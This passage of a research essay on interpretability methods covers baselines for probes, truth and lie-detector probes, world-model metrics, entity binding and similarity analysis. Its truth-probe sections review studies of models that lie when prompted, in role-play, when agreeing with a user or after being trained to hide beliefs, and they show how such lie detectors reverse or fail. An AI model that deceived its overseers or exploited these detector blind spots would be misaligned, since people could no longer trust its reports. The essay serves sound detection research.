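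Karkada and colleagues prove their results only for static embeddings. They had to leave out "May" when computing the months' circle because the word has other meanings, whereas Gemma can use the prompt to determine which meaning applies. Their theory also explains where the geometry comes from, but not whether a model uses it.

### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz applied the same baseline to two 2026 studies of feelings. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) computed a "pain direction" in each of 25 language models by subtracting the average activation for control sentences from the average for sentences about painful situations. On held-out, freely worded sentences, these directions separated pain from the controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00. Averaged static vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88, but only 0.66 to 0.71 when separating pain from intense positive experiences.

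In the latest version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues report a static baseline of their own with similar AUCs, but argue that it fails to reproduce other results. In the language models, the pain direction responded much more to conversations in which a user mistreated the model than to ones in which the user was suffering. The difference was 1.03 standard deviations, while for four static embeddings it ranged from −0.44 to 0.30. This rules out word choice as the whole explanation, but the static baseline was unlikely to do well on this test because averaging embeddings discards word order and most information about who is speaking to whom. Tagliabue and colleagues also accept that the result doesn't separate the model's own pain from the pain of whoever is about to speak.

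The other study, by Sofroniew and colleagues, found directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using stories written under instructions not to name the emotion. Barenholtz didn't have the original stories and used a set someone else had generated from the same instructions. Averaged static vectors picked the right emotion out of twelve 41–51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. A story that avoids the word "desperate" can still mention the arrests, lost jobs and broken marriages that usually appear near it.

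### How to run the baseline

A static baseline takes little compute and doesn't require access to the network. It applies the "learned" condition of Li and colleagues to word statistics. The steps below follow Barenholtz's procedure, with small additions.

1. Use the same items, labels, split and type of probe for the static vectors and the network. Score everything on the items that all of them cover, and report how many items that leaves out.
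2. Average the word vectors for each name or sentence, using at least two sets of embeddings, such as GloVe and fastText. If names are ambiguous, add entity vectors. Also average the network's own starting vectors over all the tokens.
3. Choose the network's layer on validation data taken from the training set. Repeat the test with the activations reduced to as many dimensions as the static vectors have.
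4. Find the groups that account for most of the variation, such as countries or centuries, and score an oracle that knows only the group. Then report the correlation within groups and the median error in kilometres or years. Because an ordinary probe may neglect differences within groups, train another one after removing group membership.
5. Leave out whole groups, with the layer fixed in advance. Pool the predictions for all the groups before computing R², since a single group's small variance can make its own R² meaningless.
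6. Put an uncertainty range on the difference between the network and the baseline by resampling whole countries or centuries. Places in the same country aren't independent, so resampling single places would make the range too narrow.
7. If the network wins, find out whether it only sorts items into groups more accurately or also gets relations within and between groups right. Then test it on items whose location differs from what their names suggest, such as the Paris in Texas.

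## Telling truth apart from what usually goes with it

A probe can also succeed by finding a property that the network computes but that the researcher wasn't looking for. Control tasks don't detect this mistake, because the other property is in the activations and carries over to new items. The clearest examples come from probes for truth. Researchers train these probes on statements labelled true or false, hoping to detect when a language model writes something that it internally treats as false.

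### Learning truth from labels

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six topics, including animals, cities and inventions, about half of them true. They trained small non-linear probes on the activations of Facebook's language model OPT, using five topics at a time and testing on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), using the larger LLaMA 30b and adding a seventh topic, capitals. Their probes classified 69% to 97% of the statements correctly.

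Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simpler statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and linear probes. Their own "mass-mean" probe takes its direction from two averages:

θ = (average activation of true statements) − (average activation of false statements)

In the two larger Llama-2 models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish words.

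Testing on a new topic rules out a probe that works only on cities, but not one that detects what Marks and Tegmark call "close association". "Paris" goes with "France" much as the Spanish "nariz" goes with "nose", so association can predict truth in both topics.

### How a perfect score can reverse

Suppose a network's activation for a statement has two numbers. The first is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 3 if the city and country named in the statement are closely associated and −3 if they aren't. A researcher trains a linear probe on affirmed statements only, with targets of 1 for true and −1 for false. The smallest weights that fit these targets are 0.1 and 0.3.

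| Statement | Truth | Activation | Probe's output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (1, 3) | 1 | True |
| Paris is in Japan | False | (−1, −3) | −1 | False |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | (1, −3) | −0.8 | False |
| Paris is not in France | False | (−1, 3) | 0.8 | True |

The probe is right about every affirmed statement, including new ones about other cities, but wrong about every negated one, so its AUC falls from 1 to 0. This network does have a direction for truth, but the probe relied mostly on association because association varies more and nothing in the training data separated it from truth.

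Adding the negated statements to the training data solves the problem. The weights must now satisfy w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 and w₁ − 3w₂ = 1, so w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, and the probe's output does not depend on association.

A few negated statements may not be enough to separate truth from association. If half the statements are true and a share q are negated, the correlation between truth and association in this example is 1 − 2q. With 3% negated it is still 0.94, and it reaches zero only at 50%.

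### The negation test

Levinstein and Herrmann wrote negated versions of many statements in two of the datasets, scientific facts and companies. They first tested probes trained only on affirmed statements about other topics. They then trained new probes on all the affirmed statements, plus negated statements from whichever of the two datasets they weren't testing. The table gives accuracy in percent for three late layers.

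| Test statements | Negations in training | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, affirmed | No | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Facts, negated | No | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Facts, negated | Yes | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies, affirmed | No | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Companies, negated | No | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Companies, negated | Yes | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

Without negations in training, five of the six scores on negated statements were worse than guessing, so the probes partly reversed true and false, as in the example. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably found something that merely correlates with truth, which seems right. The retrained probes are weaker evidence about the network, because only 550 of the roughly 16,600 statements used to train the probes for negated facts were negated.

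Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on equal numbers of affirmed and negated statements about cities. This improved the probes' accuracy on other datasets, mostly because the probes did better on negated statements about Spanish words.

They also tested whether their probes were detecting how probable a text is. For affirmed statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that the largest Llama-2 model gave the text. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because "France" remains the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind. The network must therefore carry information about truth beyond how plausible the text is.

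### Consistency instead of labels

Labels cause a further problem, because a probe learns to predict the label rather than the truth. Researchers can label only settled questions. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that on those questions, "true" coincides with "true and commonly believed" and "true and easy to verify online". Mistakes in the labels add to the problem. One dataset includes the statement that humans have five senses, which is doubtful but appears in many textbooks. If its label is "true", a probe that detects whether a statement appears in textbooks will outscore one that detects truth.

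In 2022 Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search. It uses pairs made of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻. The probe assigns each a number p between 0 and 1, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min[p(x⁺), p(x⁻)]²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second, the confidence loss, keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. For a pair scored 0.9 and 0.2, the total loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. It is 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and zero for 1 and 0.

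Burns and colleagues often reached more than 80% accuracy, but only 62.1% on GPT-J, the only network they tested with the same general design as Llama.

A probe that only detects the word "not" also achieves zero loss, by giving 1 to every affirmed statement and 0 to every negated one. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by subtracting each group's average activation and dividing by its standard deviation. That wasn't enough for Levinstein and Herrmann's non-linear probes on LLaMA 30b. At layer 56, their probe gave affirmed statements 0.99 on average and negated ones 0.01, and was right 57% of the time. Accuracy can't fall below 50% with this method, because researchers decide afterwards which end of the scale means "true". *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter account of the work, reports that linear probes were right 53–56% of the time, with a loss of at most 0.004.

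The method has a more general flaw, as Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2023, because arbitrary features can satisfy its consistency condition. Suppose h is 1 if a pair has some yes-or-no property, such as an even number of letters in the city's name, and 0 if it doesn't. If p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, the two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero. Levinstein and Herrmann show that adding further rules of probability doesn't help much, since "true and commonly believed" satisfies them as well as "true" does.

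A low loss shows only that the probe found some feature that divides the pairs cleanly. Which feature it finds depends on which is easiest to read from the activations.

### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for treating an internal state as a model's belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

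| Standard | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where the model should know the answer | Score a probe on settled facts |
| Coherence | It follows logic and doesn't depend on wording | Compare negations, paraphrases and statements joined by "and" |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works for every subject | Train on some subjects and test on others |
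| Use | The model relies on it, as a belief, to choose its output | Change the state and look for the matching change in output |

Herrmann and Levinstein want accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well, and coherence because it would let people treat the model as having one view of the world. Their criteria of accuracy and use correspond closely to Harding's criteria of information and use, but Harding has no counterpart to coherence or uniformity.

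No single standard is enough to show that a feature represents truth. Azaria and Mitchell's probes were accurate but failed on negations, and a probe for the word "not" can satisfy the consistency loss perfectly. Testing whether the model uses a direction can also mislead. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations for false statements about Spanish words along a truth direction. In the largest Llama-2, this moved the model's preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE" 81% of the way to its level for true statements. Using a direction computed from likely and unlikely text instead moved it 68% of the way. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 on those statements, so this experiment could hardly separate them.

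Unlike the other requirements, uniformity is one that Herrmann and Levinstein defend mainly as useful to people, who want to read a model's beliefs about questions they can't answer themselves. They accept that a model might track truth with a separate state for each subject. A probe that fails on a new subject would then show that the model has no single state for truth, but not that it fails to track truth.

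### Truth probes in newer models

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the failure on negations partly to the use of older networks. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones in six topics. The probes succeeded in none of the topics on Llama-2-7B, four on Llama-3.1-8B and all six on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But they counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, so these results show that the reversal went away, not that the probes became reliable.

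Whether a truth probe works on negated statements also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for affirmed statements about cities. Probes from layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on affirmed statements, but their AUC on negated ones was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes trained on the same statements in the middle layers worked on both kinds.

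Probes still scored lower on harder statements. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, and one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare their probes with the models' own answers, so some scores may be low because the models couldn't evaluate the statements.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the others. But these probes were close to guessing (AUC of about 0.55) when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. They did as badly when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that the user expected a false statement.

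A single probe trained on all these cases together did about as well on each as a probe trained on that case alone. So one direction can separate true from false in all of them, even though training on one case doesn't find it. The same thing happened with the two-number network. But Ying and colleagues tested the joint probe on new items of the kinds it had trained on, not on a new kind of lie.

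The network may not use that direction either. In a smaller Llama, adding the general direction to the network's processing slightly weakened its preference for correct answers, while adding most of the directions specific to one kind of truth slightly strengthened it. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. If so, the general direction would meet the standard of uniformity but not the standard of use.

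### The best and worst results

Both the most successful truth probe and some of the most complete reversals come from von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They built tests in which truth goes against one rival property at a time:

- In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, which makes a false answer more probable than the true one.
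- In the persona test, the prompt describes someone who privately believes a falsehood, without telling the model to express it.
- In the compliance test, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets.

They also had models play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They placed the character's false answer and the ordinary assistant's true answer after the same character prompt. This removes a serious confound, because a probe could otherwise identify the false answers from the prompt alone. One older probe, which reads the activations at the model's reply to "Did you lie?", scored 0.901 when each answer had its own prompt and 0.328 when both had the same one.

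The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. It includes three of the eight older probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested, along with a version of the first that they adapted to chat.

| Training material | Characters, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
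| 129,776 truthful and dishonest replies | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Chat replies plus forced wrong answers | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the compliance test, the older probes in the table almost always ranked the wrong answer above the right one. Far more training data didn't help, since the probe trained on 129,776 replies did worst.

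The last row is their new probe, an ordinary linear probe trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. A third of its training material is questions that the prompt tells the model to answer wrongly. On these questions the wrong answer is the one that complies, and the model gives it more than 99% of the probability it assigns to the two answers, so compliance and probability both point away from the truth.

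The perfect scores for likelihood and compliance aren't surprising, because the training data also broke their correlations with truth. The result for characters is more impressive, because the probe had trained on elementary facts and no role-play, yet scored at least 0.900 on the character tests in all three models that von Klinski and colleagues studied. This is good evidence that those models keep information about the true answer in linear form even while they argue for a false one.

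But other rivals probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three single-rival tests almost perfectly but still scored 0.171 on the characters. Von Klinski and colleagues also kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answers correctly, so their tests can't separate truth from what the assistant would normally say.

Lies a model learned in training are harder to detect than lies it tells because of a prompt. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 versions of Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman. They confirmed from the models' written reasoning that the belief was there. On prompted lies, two kinds of probe and a detector based on word probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing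 gives 0.5. On the trained lies, the median fell to between 0.50 and 0.65.

Cooney and colleagues also question the labels in earlier work of this kind. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may come to treat the claim as true, or may repeat it without treating it as true or false. In either case, a researcher who labels the claim a lie will blame the probe for the labelling mistake. Von Klinski and colleagues tested their probe only on prompted behaviour in single exchanges, so it isn't clear whether it would do better on trained lies.

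### Designing the data

Researchers should name the rival properties before collecting data, and work out what a probe for each one would score. The table gives these scores for three test sets, assuming each probe detects one property perfectly and nothing else.

| Test set | AUC if it detects truth | If it detects association | If it detects compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmed statements | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
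| Negated statements | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Correct sums in the wrong format, wrong sums in the right one | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe can score well on affirmed statements by tracking something that usually goes with truth, and adding more topics doesn't change that. The other two sets each rule out one such rival. It's best for the rival to be negatively correlated with truth, as it is in these sets, because if the two are merely uncorrelated, a probe that combines them can still score well above 0.5.

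The training data should break the same correlations, ideally with equal numbers of statements for every combination of truth and its rivals. With three rivals, there are 16 combinations. If that is too many, researchers can add a large block of examples in which several rivals have the opposite value from truth at the same time, as von Klinski and colleagues did.

Some subjects, sentence forms and at least one rival should appear only in the test data. Otherwise the probe may score well only because it learned to ignore the rivals that its training data separated from truth. Researchers should report every test set separately, because an AUC of 1 on affirmed statements and 0 on negated ones averages to 0.5, the score of a probe with no information. They should also choose the layer using validation data that includes both affirmed and negated statements. Researchers who used only affirmed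 statements could choose layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, where the probe reverses on negated ones.

Some properties that usually go with truth, such as being commonly believed, are very hard to rule out as what a probe detects. Researchers could test the probe on popular misconceptions, but the model may have learned those misconceptions too. Marks and Tegmark accept that their simple statements can't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe. Unless a study includes items that separate the two, researchers should claim only that the probe detects one or the other.

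## Checking the match item by item and relation by relation

A probe's average score can hide failures on particular items. Suppose that, out of 50 cities, a network has a separate internal state for each one except Oslo and Bergen, which share a state. A probe that names the city would still be right 98% of the time on a test that covers all 50 equally, because it would have to guess only between those two. Showing that a network's states match the facts one to one therefore requires checking each item separately, and then checking the relations among them.

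### Choosing the items and what carries them

Researchers first need a list of items, such as cities, weekdays or positions in a game. They also need to say what inside the network is supposed to stand for each item. I'll call this the item's carrier.

The carrier can be spread across several neurons. Suppose one neuron's activity is a city's latitude plus its longitude, and another's is its latitude minus its longitude. For Oslo, at 60 degrees north and 11 degrees east, the activities are 71 and 49. Neither neuron alone stands for latitude, but half their sum is the latitude, 60, and half their difference is the longitude, 11. Latitude's carrier here is a direction in the space of the two neurons' activities, so a search for a single neuron that tracks latitude would miss it.

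Some carriers need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. They suggest that latitude and longitude might form such a feature. Points on a circle can't be split this way, because one coordinate limits what the other can be. If a network arranges the weekdays in a circle, the natural carrier is the plane containing that circle. A carrier can also be a region, such as a cluster in which any activation counts as "Monday".

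As with probes, researchers should choose the layer, the token and the directions using one set of inputs, and run the tests on another.

### Two tests on a box of balls

A one-to-one match makes two predictions:

- Inputs that convey the same fact lead to equivalent states.
- Inputs that convey different facts lead to distinguishable states.

A small automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them, shows how to test both. For example, a box starts empty and holds at most two balls. The command P adds a ball and isn't allowed when the box is full. The command E empties the box and is always allowed. The three states are 0, 1 and 2 balls.

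The table gives the activity of the proposed carrier in three hypothetical networks that read a list of commands and predict which commands are allowed next.

| Commands | Balls | Counting network | Fullness network | History network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P E P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| P P | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| P E P P | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

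The counting network passes both tests. The fullness network gives the same state for an empty box and a box with one ball, so it fails to distinguish different facts. It can still predict the allowed commands perfectly, because P is allowed in both cases. It doesn't need to count, because the box is full exactly when the last two commands were both P.

The history network adds 3 if anyone has ever tipped out a ball, so it has two states for each number of balls. This is not a failure if later layers treat both states alike (1 and 4, for example), because the match is then one to one between numbers of balls and *groups* of states. If later layers treat them differently, the carrier stands for more than the number of balls.

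Real activations are never exactly equal, so researchers have to compare distances. They can collect several inputs for each city, such as "Oslo" and "the capital of Norway", and check that states for the same city lie closer together than states for different cities. Two states may be close only because their inputs share words, so a good test includes different wordings of the same fact and similar wordings of different facts, such as Paris in France and Paris in Texas. Researchers should report the worst-separated pair of items as well as the average, since 50 cities make 1,225 pairs and one merged pair would hardly change the average.

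### Testing states through what can follow them

Researchers can also run both tests without looking inside the network. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) base their measures on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. It implies that any two states of an automaton with no redundant states differ in which sequences of commands can follow. For example, an empty box and a box with one ball allow the same next command, but only the empty box allows the sequence P P.

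Vafa and colleagues call the shortest such sequences the boundary between two states. For the empty box and the box with one ball, the boundary contains only P P. A model accepts a sequence if it gives every step more than a chosen probability, 0.01 in the main experiments. For two inputs s₁ and s₂, the measures are

recall = share of the true boundary that the model accepts after s₁ but not after s₂

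precision = share of the model's own boundary that is really possible after s₁ but not after s₂

The distinction test applies both measures to inputs that lead to different states. The compression test applies precision to inputs that lead to the same state. The true boundary between such inputs is empty, so a pair scores 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both and 0 otherwise.

These measures detect mistakes that next-step accuracy does not. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, but its distinction recall is 0.

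The main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. The researchers turned the street map into an automaton with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on lists that gave a start and a destination, followed by directions such as "east, north". One training set contained the shortest routes between pairs of intersections, another the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third random walks.

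| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with noise | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

When the model trained on shortest routes was given new pairs of places, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. But when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the model accepted the same continuations for both only 10% of the time.

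Part of this low score may reflect the training data. A model trained only on shortest routes can be expected to give a legal but roundabout turn a probability below 0.01, which the measures count as rejecting the turn. But the model also performed badly when forced to take detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, only 69% of its routes were valid, and at 10% the share fell to 8%. For the model trained on random walks, all routes were valid at 10%, and 74% were valid at 75%.

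They also reconstructed a street map from that model's routes. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the flaws in the model's map.

The measures are limited as evidence about representation because they test outputs, not internal states. Vafa and colleagues describe them as "based only on sequences". The fullness network would get perfect scores even though its carrier merges two of the three states, because it rereads the commands at every step and always identifies which are allowed. Conversely, a network could have a separate, stable state for every intersection and still score badly because later layers use that state poorly.

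The probe results fit this second possibility, since a linear probe correctly identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time in every trained model. So the taxi study refutes the claim that the models' routes follow from a coherent street map, but not the claim that their activations contain the current position. To test the activations, researchers could take the same pairs of routes and compare the activations the two routes in each pair produce at a chosen layer.

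### Attaching facts to the right entity

Text often describes several things, and a network has to keep track of which fact belongs to which thing. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probed for this in two language models, BART and T5. One dataset, Alchemy, lists the contents of several beakers and then gives instructions such as draining one beaker or pouring it into another. The other, TextWorld, contains transcripts of text adventure games. For each beaker, the probe predicted the contents after all the instructions, using only the model's representations of the words that first described that beaker.

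The table gives the percentage of entities for which the probe got every fact right, and the percentage of whole situations in which it made no mistake.

| | Alchemy, entities | Alchemy, situations | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Network with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

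The networks clearly carry some information about how the situation has changed, because their scores are higher than those of a baseline that assumes nothing has. But with 75% accuracy per beaker, a probe whose errors are independent gets all seven beakers right only 13% of the time. A claim that the network tracks the whole situation should be judged by the score for whole situations, which is low in Alchemy.

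Li, Nye and Andreas also edited the activations for individual entities. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that the model then often, but not always, wrote instructions that fitted the edited situation.

A network could know every item in a text and still mix up the pairs. Zhang and McCoy describe the problem in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026). If an activation were just a sum of one vector for each number in a list, "2, 1, 7" and "2, 7, 1" would produce the same activation. Their solution, which goes back to earlier work on tensor products, gives each position a vector r as well as giving each number a vector f. The activation is then

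h = f₂ ⊗ r₁ + f₁ ⊗ r₂ + f₇ ⊗ r₃

where ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. If no position vector is a weighted sum of the others, one multiplication recovers the number at any chosen position. Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to small networks that copy or reverse lists of six numbers, and put the formula's output in place of the real activation. The networks gave the right answer 99.97% of the time. For sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the formula explained more than 60% of the variance in the activations of three large language models, so it is only an approximation there.

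Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied pairs in context. They told the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, for example, that Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, and asked where each person lived. They proposed that the model adds a matching label to the activations of each person and country that belong together:

state of person e in pair k = f(e) + b(k)

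state of country a in pair k = g(a) + c(k)

The vectors b(k) and c(k) are the labels, which depend on the pair but not on who or what is in it. To find the difference between the labels for two pairs, Feng and Steinhardt averaged over many texts, which cancels out the particular people and countries. They used this difference to swap labels. If the proposal is right, swapping the labels on the two countries should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the labels on the people as well should restore the original answers.

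| Change to the activations | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' labels | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's labels | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Add random vectors of the same size to the countries | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Accuracy here means agreement with the original text. The result is strong evidence because the swap changes a relation between states while leaving each state tied to its own person or country. Artiga's control for structural representation requires such a change, and few probing studies include one.

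The labels also work across tasks. With three pairs, labels taken from texts about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71 on the capitals task, compared with 0.88 for the task's own labels and 0.33 for guessing. But Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used another method.

It's less clear what the labels stand for. In these texts, the first person always goes with the first country, so a label could mark which person and country belong together or just the order in which they appear. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) traces binding to a part of the activation that mainly encodes the order of entities and attributes, whether or not the text relates them. Researchers could separate the two meanings by using texts that mention the countries in a different order from the people.

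### Comparing tables of distances

With cities or colours, the question is usually whether things that are alike in the world have similar internal states. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, tests this without training a probe:

1. Choose the items and record the network's activation for each.
2. Calculate the distance between the activations for every pair of items.
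3. Calculate the distance between the same items in the world.
4. Measure how well the two lists of distances agree, usually by comparing their order.
5. Shuffle the names of the items many times and recalculate, to see how much agreement chance would produce.

Here is an invented example with four colours.

| Pair | Distance to the eye | Distance between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Red–orange | 30 | 0.4 |
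| Orange–yellow | 40 | 0.3 |
| Red–yellow | 65 | 0.5 |
| Red–blue | 90 | 0.7 |
| Orange–blue | 100 | 0.9 |
| Yellow–blue | 120 | 0.8 |

Kendall's τ, a common measure of agreement, compares every pair of rows. The two columns agree on which distance is larger in 13 of the 15 pairs and disagree in 2, so τ is (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73. It would be 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for unrelated lists. The shuffling has to move whole colours rather than single distances, because each colour appears in three rows.

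In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) applied the method to 18 English colour words. They measured the distances between the colours themselves in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look. They placed each word in that space using 330 colour samples that 51 people had named.

Abdou and colleagues averaged each word's activation over sentences sampled from the web. At its best layer, BERT then reached a τ of 0.26, and another language model, ELECTRA, reached 0.25. Shuffling the colours removed the agreement. But fastText, a set of static embeddings, reached 0.23, so the networks' processing can account for very little of the score. The agreement also came from broad clusters, such as violet being near purple and lavender, and didn't seem to come from a consistent ordering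 within them. Probes for location have the same weakness, since they sort places into countries much better than they order places within a country.

In a second test, Abdou and colleagues trained a linear map from activations to colours. It explained 0.76 more of the variance for BERT at its best, and 0.72 more for fastText, than a control task with shuffled colours. I don't think we can learn much about the word vectors from this. To get a vector for each colour sample, they averaged the vectors of the words people used for it, weighted by how many people chose each word. A sample that half the people call "blue" and half call "green" is probably turquoise, whatever the vectors for those words are. A linear map could learn this from random word vectors, and the control with shuffled colours wouldn't detect that.

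In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) cite the colour study as part of their evidence that language models satisfy structural theories of representation. They accept that structure alone may not determine what the states refer to.

### How different systems get the same distances

Agreement between two tables of distances doesn't show that two systems respond to the same properties. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built cases in which the systems clearly respond to different properties. They trained one image-recognition network on ordinary photographs in ten categories, and another on the same photographs with one added pixel whose position indicated the category. They placed the pixels close together for categories that had similar states in the first network.

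The second network learned to rely entirely on the pixel, and its accuracy was perfect with the pixel and close to chance without it. Yet on images with the pixel, the two networks' tables of distances agreed almost as well as those of two ordinary networks. When Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels so that the distances between them were unrelated to the distances in the ordinary network's table, the agreement fell sharply.

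Recordings from the visual cortex of macaques gave a similar result. A network that relied on a small patch added to each image matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a network trained normally on photographs did.

Real datasets don't contain such carefully placed pixels, but Dujmović and colleagues argue that natural categories can have the same effect. Dogs and cats resemble each other more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture. A system that uses only shape could therefore produce similar distances to one that uses only texture.

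For city names, plausible rivals to the table of actual distances include a table that records only whether two cities are in the same country, and one based on static embeddings. Researchers should calculate how well the network's distances agree with each rival table, and choose items on which the tables differ. For example, Copenhagen is much closer to Malmö in Sweden than to Aalborg in Denmark, but the same-country table groups it with Aalborg.

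The method also can't test relations that have a direction. The distance from Monday to Tuesday equals the distance from Tuesday to Monday, so a table of distances doesn't show which day comes first.

### Circles of days and months

Engels and colleagues found that several language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. They found the circles with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild each activation from a small number of directions. They then tested whether the models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is".

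| Model | Days correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task, so having such a structure doesn't mean being able to calculate with it. For the other models, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to map the activation at the day's name to a point on a circle:

(cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7))

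If Monday is day 0, it is at (1, 0) on the circle and Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78). The researchers then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the model's answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did.

The plane therefore carries information about which day is in the prompt. But the experiment doesn't show that the model uses how the points are arranged on the circle. If the model looked up what to do for each of the seven points separately, moving the activation from Monday's point to Thursday's would change the answer in the same way.

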